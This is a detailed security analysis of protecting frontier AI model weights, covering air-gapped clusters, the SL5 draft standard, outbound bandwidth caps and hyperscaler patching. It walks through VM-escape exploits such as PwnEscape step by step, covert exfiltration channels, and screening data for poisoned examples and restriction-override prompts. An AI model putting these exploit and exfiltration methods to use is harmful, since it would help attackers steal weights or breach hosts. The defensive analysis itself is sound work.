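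Outsiders can't work out from known incidents how often providers catch intruders, because a provider has little reason to announce an intruder it stopped on the first day.

A customer can learn more by asking how many people and programs can reach its data, and how often they do. Somebody can check every access individually if a handful of people reach the data a few times a month, but when thousands do so every day, even an excellent detector will raise far more false alerts than real ones.

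## What does an isolated or air-gapped cluster add?

A provider can reduce the number of people and programs that can reach a workload by separating it from the rest of the cloud. This table lists degrees of separation, and each row includes the separation of the rows above it.

| Arrangement | What it separates | What the customer still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Own account and virtual network | Permissions and network traffic | Hosts, network equipment, control plane and staff |
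| Dedicated hosts | Servers, so no other tenant runs on them | Network equipment, control plane and staff |
| Government region | Data centres and accounts, usually with limits on who may work there | The provider's software, hardware designs and some of its staff |
| Disconnected region or appliance | The network, with no link to the internet or the provider's public cloud | The provider's software, hardware designs and suppliers |

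Dedicated hosts would stop a stranger from running L1TF Reloaded on the same machine as a victim, but they would not have protected against the Actor token flaw Mollema found, because customers with their own servers still used the same identity system as everyone else. A government region shares fewer systems with other customers. Even so, Microsoft's cloud for the Defense Department still relied on engineers in China working under escort.

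AWS runs disconnected Secret and Top Secret regions for US government agencies, and Microsoft runs equivalent Azure regions. Google sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which runs at the customer's site without a connection to Google. Microsoft put GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud in 2024, and Google made Gemini available on its air-gapped product in 2025.

These deployments protect the agencies' prompts and documents more than the models. If the developer also serves the same model to the public from ordinary data centres, a thief can try to steal the weights from those instead.

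RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could provide enough isolation even for SL4. Its SL4 benchmark allows weights only in protected setups physically separate from the outside world, except for a few tightly defined connections. The customer's hardware needs at least its own room. RAND thought a provider might be able to offer this through "a more boutique service".

### How anything gets in

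An isolated cluster still needs software updates, training data and sometimes new models. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets out a procedure for data from outside:

1. The data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
2. Automated detectors look for content designed to attack AI systems, such as poisoned training examples or prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. They check everything a model might read, including code, configuration files, images and audio.
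3. Data that passes can move inside. Anything the detectors flag or can't process goes into quarantine, where people review either all of it or a sample.
4. The organisation records which version of the detector checked which data, so it can scan the data again when detection improves.

The second step is the weak one because no one has a reliable test for whether a document will corrupt a model trained on it. A signature check on firmware, by contrast, gives a definite answer. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They require companies to invest in better detection without knowing whether it will succeed.

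Software for the most sensitive machines also has to be tested and signed, which delays security patches. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives a company seven days to install critical updates on its production systems. A company can often update connected systems automatically, but for an isolated cluster it has to bring in, check and sign each patch first. Until the patch is installed, an intruder who is already inside can exploit the flaw it fixes.

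Attestation also becomes harder, because an isolated cluster can't connect to NVIDIA's service to check whether a GPU's certificates are still valid. Its staff would have to import the list of revoked certificates and trust it until the next delivery.

### Attacks across the gap

Attackers have been crossing air gaps for years. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that found, over a 15-year period, 17 families of malware built to reach air-gapped networks through USB devices. ESET suspected state involvement in all of them. Almost half ran automatically when someone plugged in the device, and many went unnoticed for years. RAND also cites press reports that the Stuxnet worm entered Iran's nuclear facilities through hacked suppliers and that a mole working for the Dutch helped the operation.

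Some attacks exploit the staff's wish to keep systems running. An intruder might break an important service, hoping that engineers will connect a debugging device to the isolated network to fix it. RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids such a connection even if the system is down, a rule that will be hard to follow when thousands of expensive accelerators are idle.

Isolated networks can also connect to the outside by accident. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that test for them. In 2026, some AI test environments had working routes to the internet even though their operators believed they were isolated. To detect such connections, RAND recommends running software inside the protected setup that keeps trying to reach an outside address.

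Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers without any network, using ultrasound from the internal speakers or radio signals from a disk cable or memory bus. These channels are slow, so a thief would use them to steal a decryption key rather than the weights, as with L1TF Reloaded. At SL4, RAND recommends removing cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts where feasible and filling unused USB ports with epoxy.

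Isolation makes staff more useful to an attacker, since someone has to carry the drives, approve the updates and enter the building. Starting at SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 50 people should be able to enter an isolated network with direct access to the weights, and no more than 20 should be able to copy them.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft standard, is a non-profit effort whose technical group includes engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of the standard, published in March 2026, mostly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

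The draft describes one isolated network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 network, has no connection to any external network. It can include offices and data centres in several cities, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

The SL5 network contains weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. An enclave has to fit in a single facility. It runs only software that the company has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Experiments that haven't had a full human review, including code written by the AI models, run outside the enclave in confined environments with few privileges.

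The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped, but it also lets them receive code and answer requests from the SL5 network. In practice, the air gap surrounds the SL5 network as a whole, and each enclave has a narrow connection to the rest of that network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave through that connection.

The building rules are based on US intelligence agencies' standards for rooms that hold secret material. The protected rooms have shielding to keep radio signals in, and normally no windows. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Only staff with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels may enter without an escort.

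Thiergart and colleagues leave several important questions open:

- **Vetting.** A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. The authors don't know whether private vetting can ever be sufficient for SL5 or whether governments will have to help. They also haven't settled how to screen foreign staff to the same standard, or how far privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois allow the monitoring they want.
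- **Long-distance links.** It is uncertain whether any encrypted link between cities can withstand the most capable states, even with two or more encryption devices.
- **Distributed training.** Enclaves in different facilities can't connect directly over a network. A company that wants to train one model across several sites would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives.
- **Certification.** The company's own security chief would certify its buildings. The authors ask how much that is worth compared with government approval.

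The restriction on distributed training could be a serious drawback. Machines that train a model together usually exchange updates at every step, often within seconds. The draft's one suggestion, which it calls speculative, is to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts, and have the sites exchange updates once a day by courier. If a training step normally takes ten seconds, the sites would exchange updates once every 8,640 steps instead of at every step. Researchers would need training methods that still work when the sites' copies of the model diverge for a whole day.

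### How slow does the connection have to be?

A limit on outbound bandwidth uses the size of the weights against the thief. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The time needed to copy them is

time = size in bits / bits per second.

At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed in a data centre, the copy takes about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 185 days. But the thief may not need an exact copy. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the size to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality, and reduces the time at 1 megabit a second to about 46 days.

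For SL4, RAND suggested limiting outgoing data each year to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5%. For SL5, it proposed allowing at most 50 GB a month to leave the isolated network, counting drives and paper as well as network traffic.

| Outbound limit | Average speed | Time for 2 TB | Time for 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 10,000 megabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
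| 1 megabit a second | 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| RAND's SL5 limit, 50 GB a month | about 0.15 megabits a second | 40 months | 10 months |
| RAND's SL4 example, 5% a year | about 0.025 megabits a second | 20 years | 5 years |

For a model of this size, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 example. The two limits are equal only for weights of 12 terabytes. SL5 is still stricter overall, because it includes the SL4 measures and requires several people to approve anything that leaves. RAND said a more accurate SL4 figure would require further research.

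Thiergart and colleagues say companies should set the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect, so that theft would take unacceptably long. They list the exact threshold as an open question.

Detection times help show what "unacceptably long" might mean. At 1 megabit a second, Mandiant's median detection time of 122 days for espionage is too short to copy the full two terabytes but more than long enough to copy the compressed version. The 393-day average in the BRICKSTORM cases would be long enough to copy the compressed weights even under RAND's limit of 50 GB a month. To make copying the compressed weights take two years, a company would have to keep the connection below about 0.063 megabits a second.

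At 0.063 megabits a second and about four bytes a token, such a connection can carry about 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words, each second. That is enough to supply roughly 375 people with text as fast as they can read it. It is far too little for a popular public service, and may also be too little for the use the Task Force mainly has in mind, in which AI models carry out most of a company's AI research and produce large amounts of code and data.

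The draft suggests several ways to save bandwidth. Systems that need a lot of data can move into the enclave. The enclave can also strip out a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or send only a summary of results. A powerful model inside could write a short plan for an experiment that less capable models outside would carry out.

### What the cap doesn't stop

The cap protects only large assets. At 1 megabit a second, a megabyte of source code leaves in eight seconds, and a password or an important research idea takes much less time. The draft lists AI research and software among the assets to be protected, but the company has to rely on other defences for these. According to the draft, the cap also won't work if the outputs that have to leave are nearly as large as the model.

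Keeping copies of the weights in several places also weakens the protection that a slow connection gives. If four enclaves hold the same weights and each has its own 1-megabit connection, an intruder who controls all four can take a different quarter from each and finish the theft in 46 days, even without compression.

Drives are another way around the cap. The draft requires companies to use encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the connection, and two terabytes fits on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. A thief would also need the key, but whoever handles these transfers is an obvious target. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires any storage device that leaves the isolated network to hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, or 20 GB in this example. A thief would have to take out 100 full devices to steal the model, or 25 if it were compressed.

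RAND makes an exception for moving the weights, which would travel in a specialised hardware security module. This device would run and fine-tune the model but could never output the weights. RAND expected companies to use such devices to serve models to the public at SL5, because SL5's isolated network allows so little data out. RAND knew of no working example in 2024.

### An AI company's use of the idea

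Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It called these controls more experimental than its other new measures and didn't publish a limit. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

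Anthropic's limits therefore depend on detection, whereas the hardware cap in the SL5 draft should hold even if nobody notices the theft. Anthropic also reported that setting a limit, whatever the exact speed, helped its staff detect and respond to intrusions, because they had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

The security standard that these controls supported didn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or insiders with access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and described bandwidth limits as a step towards that.

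### What isolation costs

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 study, estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take tens of billions of dollars, a substantial sum even for companies that spend heavily on data centres. He thinks no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states. He proposes starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. Engineers could use these sites to solve design problems cheaply, and the sites could also house a model found after training to be dangerous if stolen.

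Nevo doubts that companies will pay for this themselves. A company suffers only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind its competitors if it alone accepts the expense and delay. He therefore wants the US government to own the full-scale sites and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with some national laboratories.

Slower research may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. A researcher who wants to examine a model's weights in an enclave can't just try a few lines of code, because every program must be tested and signed first. Researchers also can't simply download a new tool or copy a large set of results out of the enclave.

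The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether bandwidth limits are worthwhile. Some considered them an incredibly useful defence that needn't interfere much with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would do severe harm. The experts also disagreed about access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people who can reach them falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much an isolated cluster slows research, so the experts are still relying on judgement.

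The Task Force proposes preparing the isolation without switching it on. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months. Researchers could then work normally until a model became important enough to justify the restrictions.

This weakens the objection about research speed, but it requires a company to recognise the right moment at least several months ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, the industry will probably reach automated AI research before it reaches SL5. Also, if an intruder copied the weights while the cluster was still connected, isolating the cluster later protects only the versions trained afterwards.

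## How much harder is a hyperscaler to compromise than an ordinary company?

A sensible baseline is a mid-sized company that runs its own servers, since most companies choose between doing that and using a hyperscaler's ordinary service, and few will build an isolated cluster. The company buys servers from a commercial manufacturer and relies on the firmware and baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that come with them. It divides the servers into virtual machines with free Linux software, and its few administrators have permanent accounts with access to everything.

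Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of how hard hyperscalers and ordinary companies are to compromise. A fair test would give equally skilled teams the same time and money to break into each kind of company, then count how often they succeeded. Without such a test, the comparison has to rely on the routes open to an attacker and a few indirect measures.

### Five routes

| Route | Ordinary company | Hyperscaler | Strength of the evidence |
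|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Commodity firmware, which administrators often update late | A separate chip checks firmware at each start | Good for the designs, but outsiders have tested few production servers |
| Neighbouring workloads | No strangers on its servers | Strangers may share a host | Strong, because researchers have attacked production clouds |
| Insiders | A few people can reach everything | Many more people, each with limited or temporary access | Moderate for the designs, weak for how well they work |
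| Stolen credentials | One administrator's login may open everything | The same is true of each customer's own account | Strong, from many real intrusions |
| Physical access | A locked room or rented rack | Guarded buildings and encrypted disks | Weak, because it comes mostly from the providers |

Hyperscalers are probably furthest ahead of ordinary companies in firmware security. A Google server running firmware as outdated as that on the machines iLOBleed infected should be unable to join its cluster.

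An ordinary company faces less risk from neighbouring workloads because it doesn't rent machines to strangers. An intruder has to break into one of its virtual machines before a hypervisor flaw becomes useful. But escaping from that virtual machine may then be easier than it would be at a hyperscaler. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an escape from QEMU, the program that imitates hardware for virtual machines on most Linux systems. The attack works only if QEMU's remote-screen server is on, which Calif says is the default in most installations without a monitor, including those that use the popular management tools Proxmox and OpenStack.

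Strict controls on production systems don't cover everything an employee can take. In *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, says that a Google engineer took more than 500 chip design documents. Those files belonged to Google, not a tenant, so the case doesn't show that the limits on access to customers' data failed.

### What an escape from a virtual machine sells for

If hypervisors are hard to break, working exploits for them should be expensive. Google runs a contest, kvmCTF, for attacks on the Linux hypervisor KVM that use previously unreported flaws. Rewards ranged from $10,000 for a limited memory read to $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine to its host (Google, 2024).

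Hyunwoo Kim won the top reward with a flaw called Januscape. KVM keeps its own page tables for some guests and reuses old ones to save work (Paganini, 2026, *Januscape*). It chose which tables to reuse by memory address without checking their type. A guest could exploit this to make the hypervisor write into memory it had already released for another purpose. Any tenant can try this on a host that allows nested virtualisation, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines. The flaw had been in Linux since 2010. Kim published code that crashes the host and every other tenant's machine on it, but withheld a complete exploit that takes over the host.

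A few months later, Paulos Yibelo received only $50,000 for PwnEscape, which also gave him control of a host. That was the maximum prize in a contest held by Vercel, which runs customers' code in isolated virtual machines. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* quotes an unverified claim, by an engineer known only by an alias, that the exploit would fetch $1 million on the underground market.

The fivefold difference between two legal buyers' prices suggests that a bounty mainly measures what a defender will pay, rather than what the attack cost to develop or what a criminal or a state would pay for it. The kvmCTF target is also simpler than a real cloud because it is one host with one guest. A contestant doesn't have to get onto the same host as a particular victim or get past the defenses a provider adds.

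The price also doesn't distinguish a hyperscaler from an ordinary company, because both may run the same code. According to Wilhelm (2021), almost all large cloud and hosting providers except Azure used KVM. Hyperscalers and ordinary companies differ in what they have built around that code and how quickly they can fix it.

### How fast a fix reaches every server

The KVM flaws of 2026 give a rough comparison of patching speed. Linux's maintainers released fixed versions for Januscape on 4 July, and Kim's findings became public two days later. By then Google was already installing the fix on its running hosts. Google Cloud told customers in its *Security bulletins* that they didn't need to restart or update anything.

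The smaller provider Cyso also moved quickly, but most of its customers' virtual machines had to reboot, according to its *Preventive emergency maintenance on our cloud platform*. A company that runs its own hosts usually also waits for its Linux distributor to prepare a fix. On 11 July, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) offered mitigations to users of Ubuntu, one of the most common distributions.

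The gap was clearer in August with Zapscape, another escape that Kim found in the same part of KVM. Google had already patched all its affected hosts when it announced the flaw on 7 August. It advised people who ran their own hosts to update as soon as their distributors released a patch.

Hyperscalers sometimes aren't affected by a flaw that affects others. In 2015, a QEMU flaw called VENOM affected many virtualisation systems. Fortune's *Amazon says its cloud not bitten by Venom flaw* (2015) reported that AWS said its customers faced no risk, while its competitor Rackspace had to patch part of its infrastructure. AWS also said that the Linux flaw PwnEscape didn't affect its main computing services. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that Linux merged the fix on 14 October. Two large Linux distributors, SUSE and Ubuntu, were still preparing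 some of their fixes at the end of that month, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

Vercel's service was vulnerable even though it ran on AWS. Vercel rents whole servers from AWS and runs its own virtual machines on them, so it is responsible for the hypervisor and the host's operating system. A customer that does this keeps AWS's firmware checks but gives up the protection of AWS's hypervisor.

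These cases favour the hyperscalers, but the timing is less impressive than it looks. Google ran the contest in which Kim first used Januscape, so it probably knew about the flaw before most companies did, and its notice doesn't give the date it finished patching. Google also sometimes has to wait for suppliers. At the end of July it was still applying Broadcom's patches to the service that runs VMware's hypervisor for customers.

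### Flaws that crossed between customers

Another possible measure is how often one cloud customer can reach another's data. Google's bulletins describe at least four such flaws between February and July 2026, none of them in the hypervisor:

- An attacker could take over another customer's code repository in three Google services for data work.
- Firebase Studio, a tool for building apps, let users download other customers' source code.
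- A function in the Google Cloud console leaked other customers' request logs.
- Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI models, gave storage folders predictable names in its experiment-tracking software.

The Vertex AI flaw matters most to an AI company. An attacker could create a folder with the expected name before the customer did, and the customer's software would then use the attacker's folder. This wouldn't have required a $250,000 exploit. Google says the flaw could have let someone without a login steal or poison models and run code in another customer's environment.

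Google lists these as flaws it has fixed, and the notices don't report that anyone exploited them. We can't calculate a breach rate from them, because no one knows how many similar flaws remain or how many intruders went unnoticed. An ordinary company has no such flaws on its own servers because it has no other customers there, so its count of zero doesn't measure how secure it is.

### How cloud intrusions begin

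Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that intruders shifted during 2025 from exploiting weak passwords and settings to exploiting unpatched third-party software, such as React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Third-party software accounted for 44.5% of entries in the second half of the year, according to a figure quoted in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026). In the same period, weak or absent credentials accounted for 27%, according to ISMS.online's *The Path of Least Resistance*, and incorrect settings for 21%.

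Google Cloud says these attacks took place in customers' environments and didn't breach Google itself. The customer chose the vulnerable software, the password or the setting. An attacker could have exploited the same weakness on a server in the customer's own office.

In the same report, compromised identities played a part in 83% of intrusions into cloud services and online software, according to Expert Insights' *83% of Breaches Now Tied to Account Compromise, Google Warns* (2026). That figure covers services from many companies. It does not necessarily contradict the decline in credentials, because an intrusion can involve a stolen identity without starting with one. For example, an attacker might get in through an unpatched website and then steal an access key from it.

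The samples behind these shares may also be small. For the first half of 2025, Chuvakin's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #12 Is Out!* gives 47.1% for credentials, 29.4% for settings and 11.8% for attacks through programming and user interfaces. Google Cloud adds 2.9% for flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. All four percentages would fit a sample of 34 incidents, with 16, 10, 4 and 1 in these categories. If so, the reported rise in remote code execution from 2.9% to 13.6% started from a single incident.

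These shares also don't measure how likely a customer is to suffer a breach. If a provider stopped every attack on its own systems, all the remaining intrusions would begin with customers, whether there were ten intrusions or ten million.

### The cheapest route sets the price

An attacker who wants a customer's data needs only one route to work. The cost of the attack is therefore the cost of the cheapest one:

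cost of attack = min(cost of route 1, cost of route 2, …).

The following example uses invented numbers. It starts with an ordinary cloud customer. The provider then hardens its hypervisor, and finally the customer's administrator gets a login method that resists phishing.

| Route | At the start | Hypervisor hardened | Administrator protected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a neighbouring virtual machine | $400,000 | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
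| Bribe one of the provider's staff | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Phish the customer's administrator | $5,000 | $5,000 | $600,000 |
| **Cheapest route** | **$5,000** | **$5,000** | **$600,000** |

Making the hypervisor ten times harder to break doesn't help this customer while a $5,000 phishing campaign still works. Once the administrator is protected, the hardening raises the cost of an attack from $400,000 to $600,000.

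No single multiple describes how much harder a hyperscaler is to compromise, because the difference depends on the customer's own security. A company that moves to the cloud but keeps its careless login habits may gain almost no protection against phishing. A company that has already fixed its easily exploited weaknesses gains much more, because how hard an attack is then depends on the provider's defences.

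ISMS.online interprets Google's figures as showing that attackers turned to unpatched software because Google made credentials harder to abuse. That may be right, but the percentages alone don't establish it. For example, if there had been 100 intrusions in the first half of 2025, 47 of them through credentials, and 174 in the second half, again with 47 through credentials, the credential share would have fallen from 47% to 27% without any attacker changing methods.

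The formula also assumes every attacker has the same options. An attacker who works for the provider doesn't need to bribe an insider, and one who already has a hypervisor exploit can reuse it on other hosts at little extra cost until the provider fixes the flaw. Some attackers will also pay more to lower their risk of being caught.

### Fewer breaches, but all at once

A shared provider can reduce the number of breaches and still make the worst year much worse. Suppose 1,000 firms run their own servers, and each has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. The expected number of victims is

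1,000 × 0.05 = 50.

Now suppose all 1,000 move to one provider, which has a 0.5% chance of a breach that exposes every customer:

1,000 × 0.005 = 5.

Using the shared provider cuts the average number of firms breached per year by 90%. But if the separate firms' breaches are independent, between 36 and 64 firms are breached in nearly every year, and a year in which all 1,000 are breached is practically impossible. With the shared provider, all 1,000 are breached together in one year out of 200 on average, and none are breached in the other years. The chance of this happening at least once in two decades is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.

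The shared provider is still the better choice if 1,000 breaches at once do 1,000 times the harm of one. The two arrangements are equally risky if each victim loses ten times as much in a mass breach as it would if breached alone. That could happen if the victims were hospitals, banks and power companies that depend on one another, or if there weren't enough specialists to help them all recover.

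The comparison so far leaves out breaches that customers cause themselves. Suppose that 4 of the original 5 percentage points come from stolen logins and other mistakes that continue after a firm moves to the cloud. The expected number of victims is then about 45 rather than 5, and there is still a risk that every customer is compromised in the same year.

Real cases fall between the two extremes. Storm-0558, for example, used its stolen key against only a small fraction of the mailboxes it could have opened. Limited time and fear of detection can keep an intruder from doing all the damage that their access allows.

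Separate firms aren't fully independent either. Januscape affected Linux hosts in company server rooms as well as in clouds, and PwnEscape affected versions of Linux going back many years. If a thousand firms run the same unpatched software, they can all be compromised at once through the same flaw, and each firm then has to install the fix itself.

### A state that wants one model

A state seeking the weights of a leading model wants to breach one particular company, or perhaps one of two or three, so how many of 1,000 firms it could breach doesn't matter to it. It can also spend far more on the attack than an ordinary firm's data would justify.

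Google's top bounty of $250,000 is 25 times the $10,000 budget RAND assumes for a capable individual (OC2), but only 2.5% of the $10 million it assumes for a standard state operation (OC4). For a top-priority operation with a budget of $1 billion, the price of an exploit hardly matters. A state might therefore choose a hypervisor exploit or a planted employee over a cheap phishing attack that could alert the target.

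A hyperscaler's defences still help against a state by forcing it to use scarcer methods or involve more people. But the 0.5% in the earlier example can't stay fixed, because a provider that holds the weights of several leading companies is a more valuable target than any one of them, which gives states reason to try harder. A company that moves its weights there gets better protection but also faces more capable attackers.

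An attacker's easiest route may also be through the AI company. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading AI developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much lower. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody states these levels publicly. Her informed guess is now more than a year old and doesn't cover the clouds these companies use. But if it was right, a state could have bypassed even a very secure cloud by attacking the AI company's staff and accounts.

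Other assessments support a similar conclusion but don't give a rating. Anthropic's security standard from that month excluded some insiders from the threats it covered, so the company wasn't claiming to meet RAND's SL3 in full. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, write that AI developers face state threats that no company can handle alone.

For one paper, more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and other fields ranked possible security measures. They put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth. The ranking suggests they didn't expect technical defences to be enough. Several employees of Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, co-wrote the paper, which discloses that some of its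 recommendations could benefit the firm.

### AI that finds hypervisor flaws

All these estimates assume that finding a serious flaw requires scarce experts. AI models are making that less true. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The researchers gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability, then let it read the code and test its ideas without further help.

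One of the flaws was in a virtual machine monitor, a program that runs virtual machines on a host. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a production system written in a memory-safe language, which normally prevents a program from writing outside its own buffers. But software that controls hardware has to bypass those protections in places, and in one of those places the model found a mistake that let a guest virtual machine write outside the intended area of the host program's memory. The model could easily have crashed the host but didn't manage to build a working escape. A proof of memory safety like the one AWS wrote for the Nitro Isolation Engine should rule out this kind of mistake in the operations it covers.

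By autumn, researchers using AI had completed an escape. Yibelo's team did most of the reasoning for PwnEscape with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaw is in the way Linux handles network packets from guests:

1. The guest sends a 28-byte packet and tells the host where to write a checksum, a number used to detect errors.
2. The host has already checked the packet's 20-byte header. It then writes the checksum over the field that records the header's length, which changes the length from 20 to 60.
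3. The host trusts its earlier check and copies 60 bytes, including 32 that lie outside the packet.
4. Those 32 bytes reveal part of the host's memory to the guest.

The team built on this leak to read and write the host's memory. They then found the program that ran the guest and made it run a function of their choice with full administrator rights. They had left out the jailer, a standard extra barrier that production systems are supposed to use and that would have limited what they could do next.

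The team put the cost of using the model at under $700, far below the $50,000 bounty, but that figure leaves out the researchers' time and skill. It also leaves out failed projects, so it may understate what such a search usually costs. Carlini and colleagues make this point about a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. All thousand runs together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

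Turning a flaw into a working attack is also getting easier. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, built a working exploit from known Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote system and had a working exploit the next morning. RAND's levels describe attackers partly by their budget and expertise, and an attacker with $10,000 can now do more than RAND assumed in 2024. A system that qualified for SL2 then may therefore no longer qualify, even if the system hasn't changed.

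Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, partly because they can find bugs before releasing new code. The researchers also warn of a difficult transition. When they wrote, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

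Hyperscalers patch faster than ordinary companies, so they are better placed for that transition. AI models can turn a published fix into an attack on everyone who hasn't installed it, so each day of delay in patching becomes more dangerous. Kim, who found three KVM escapes in 2026, expects more to appear. In *Zapscape*, he advises anyone who runs hosts to set up a patching process they can sustain.
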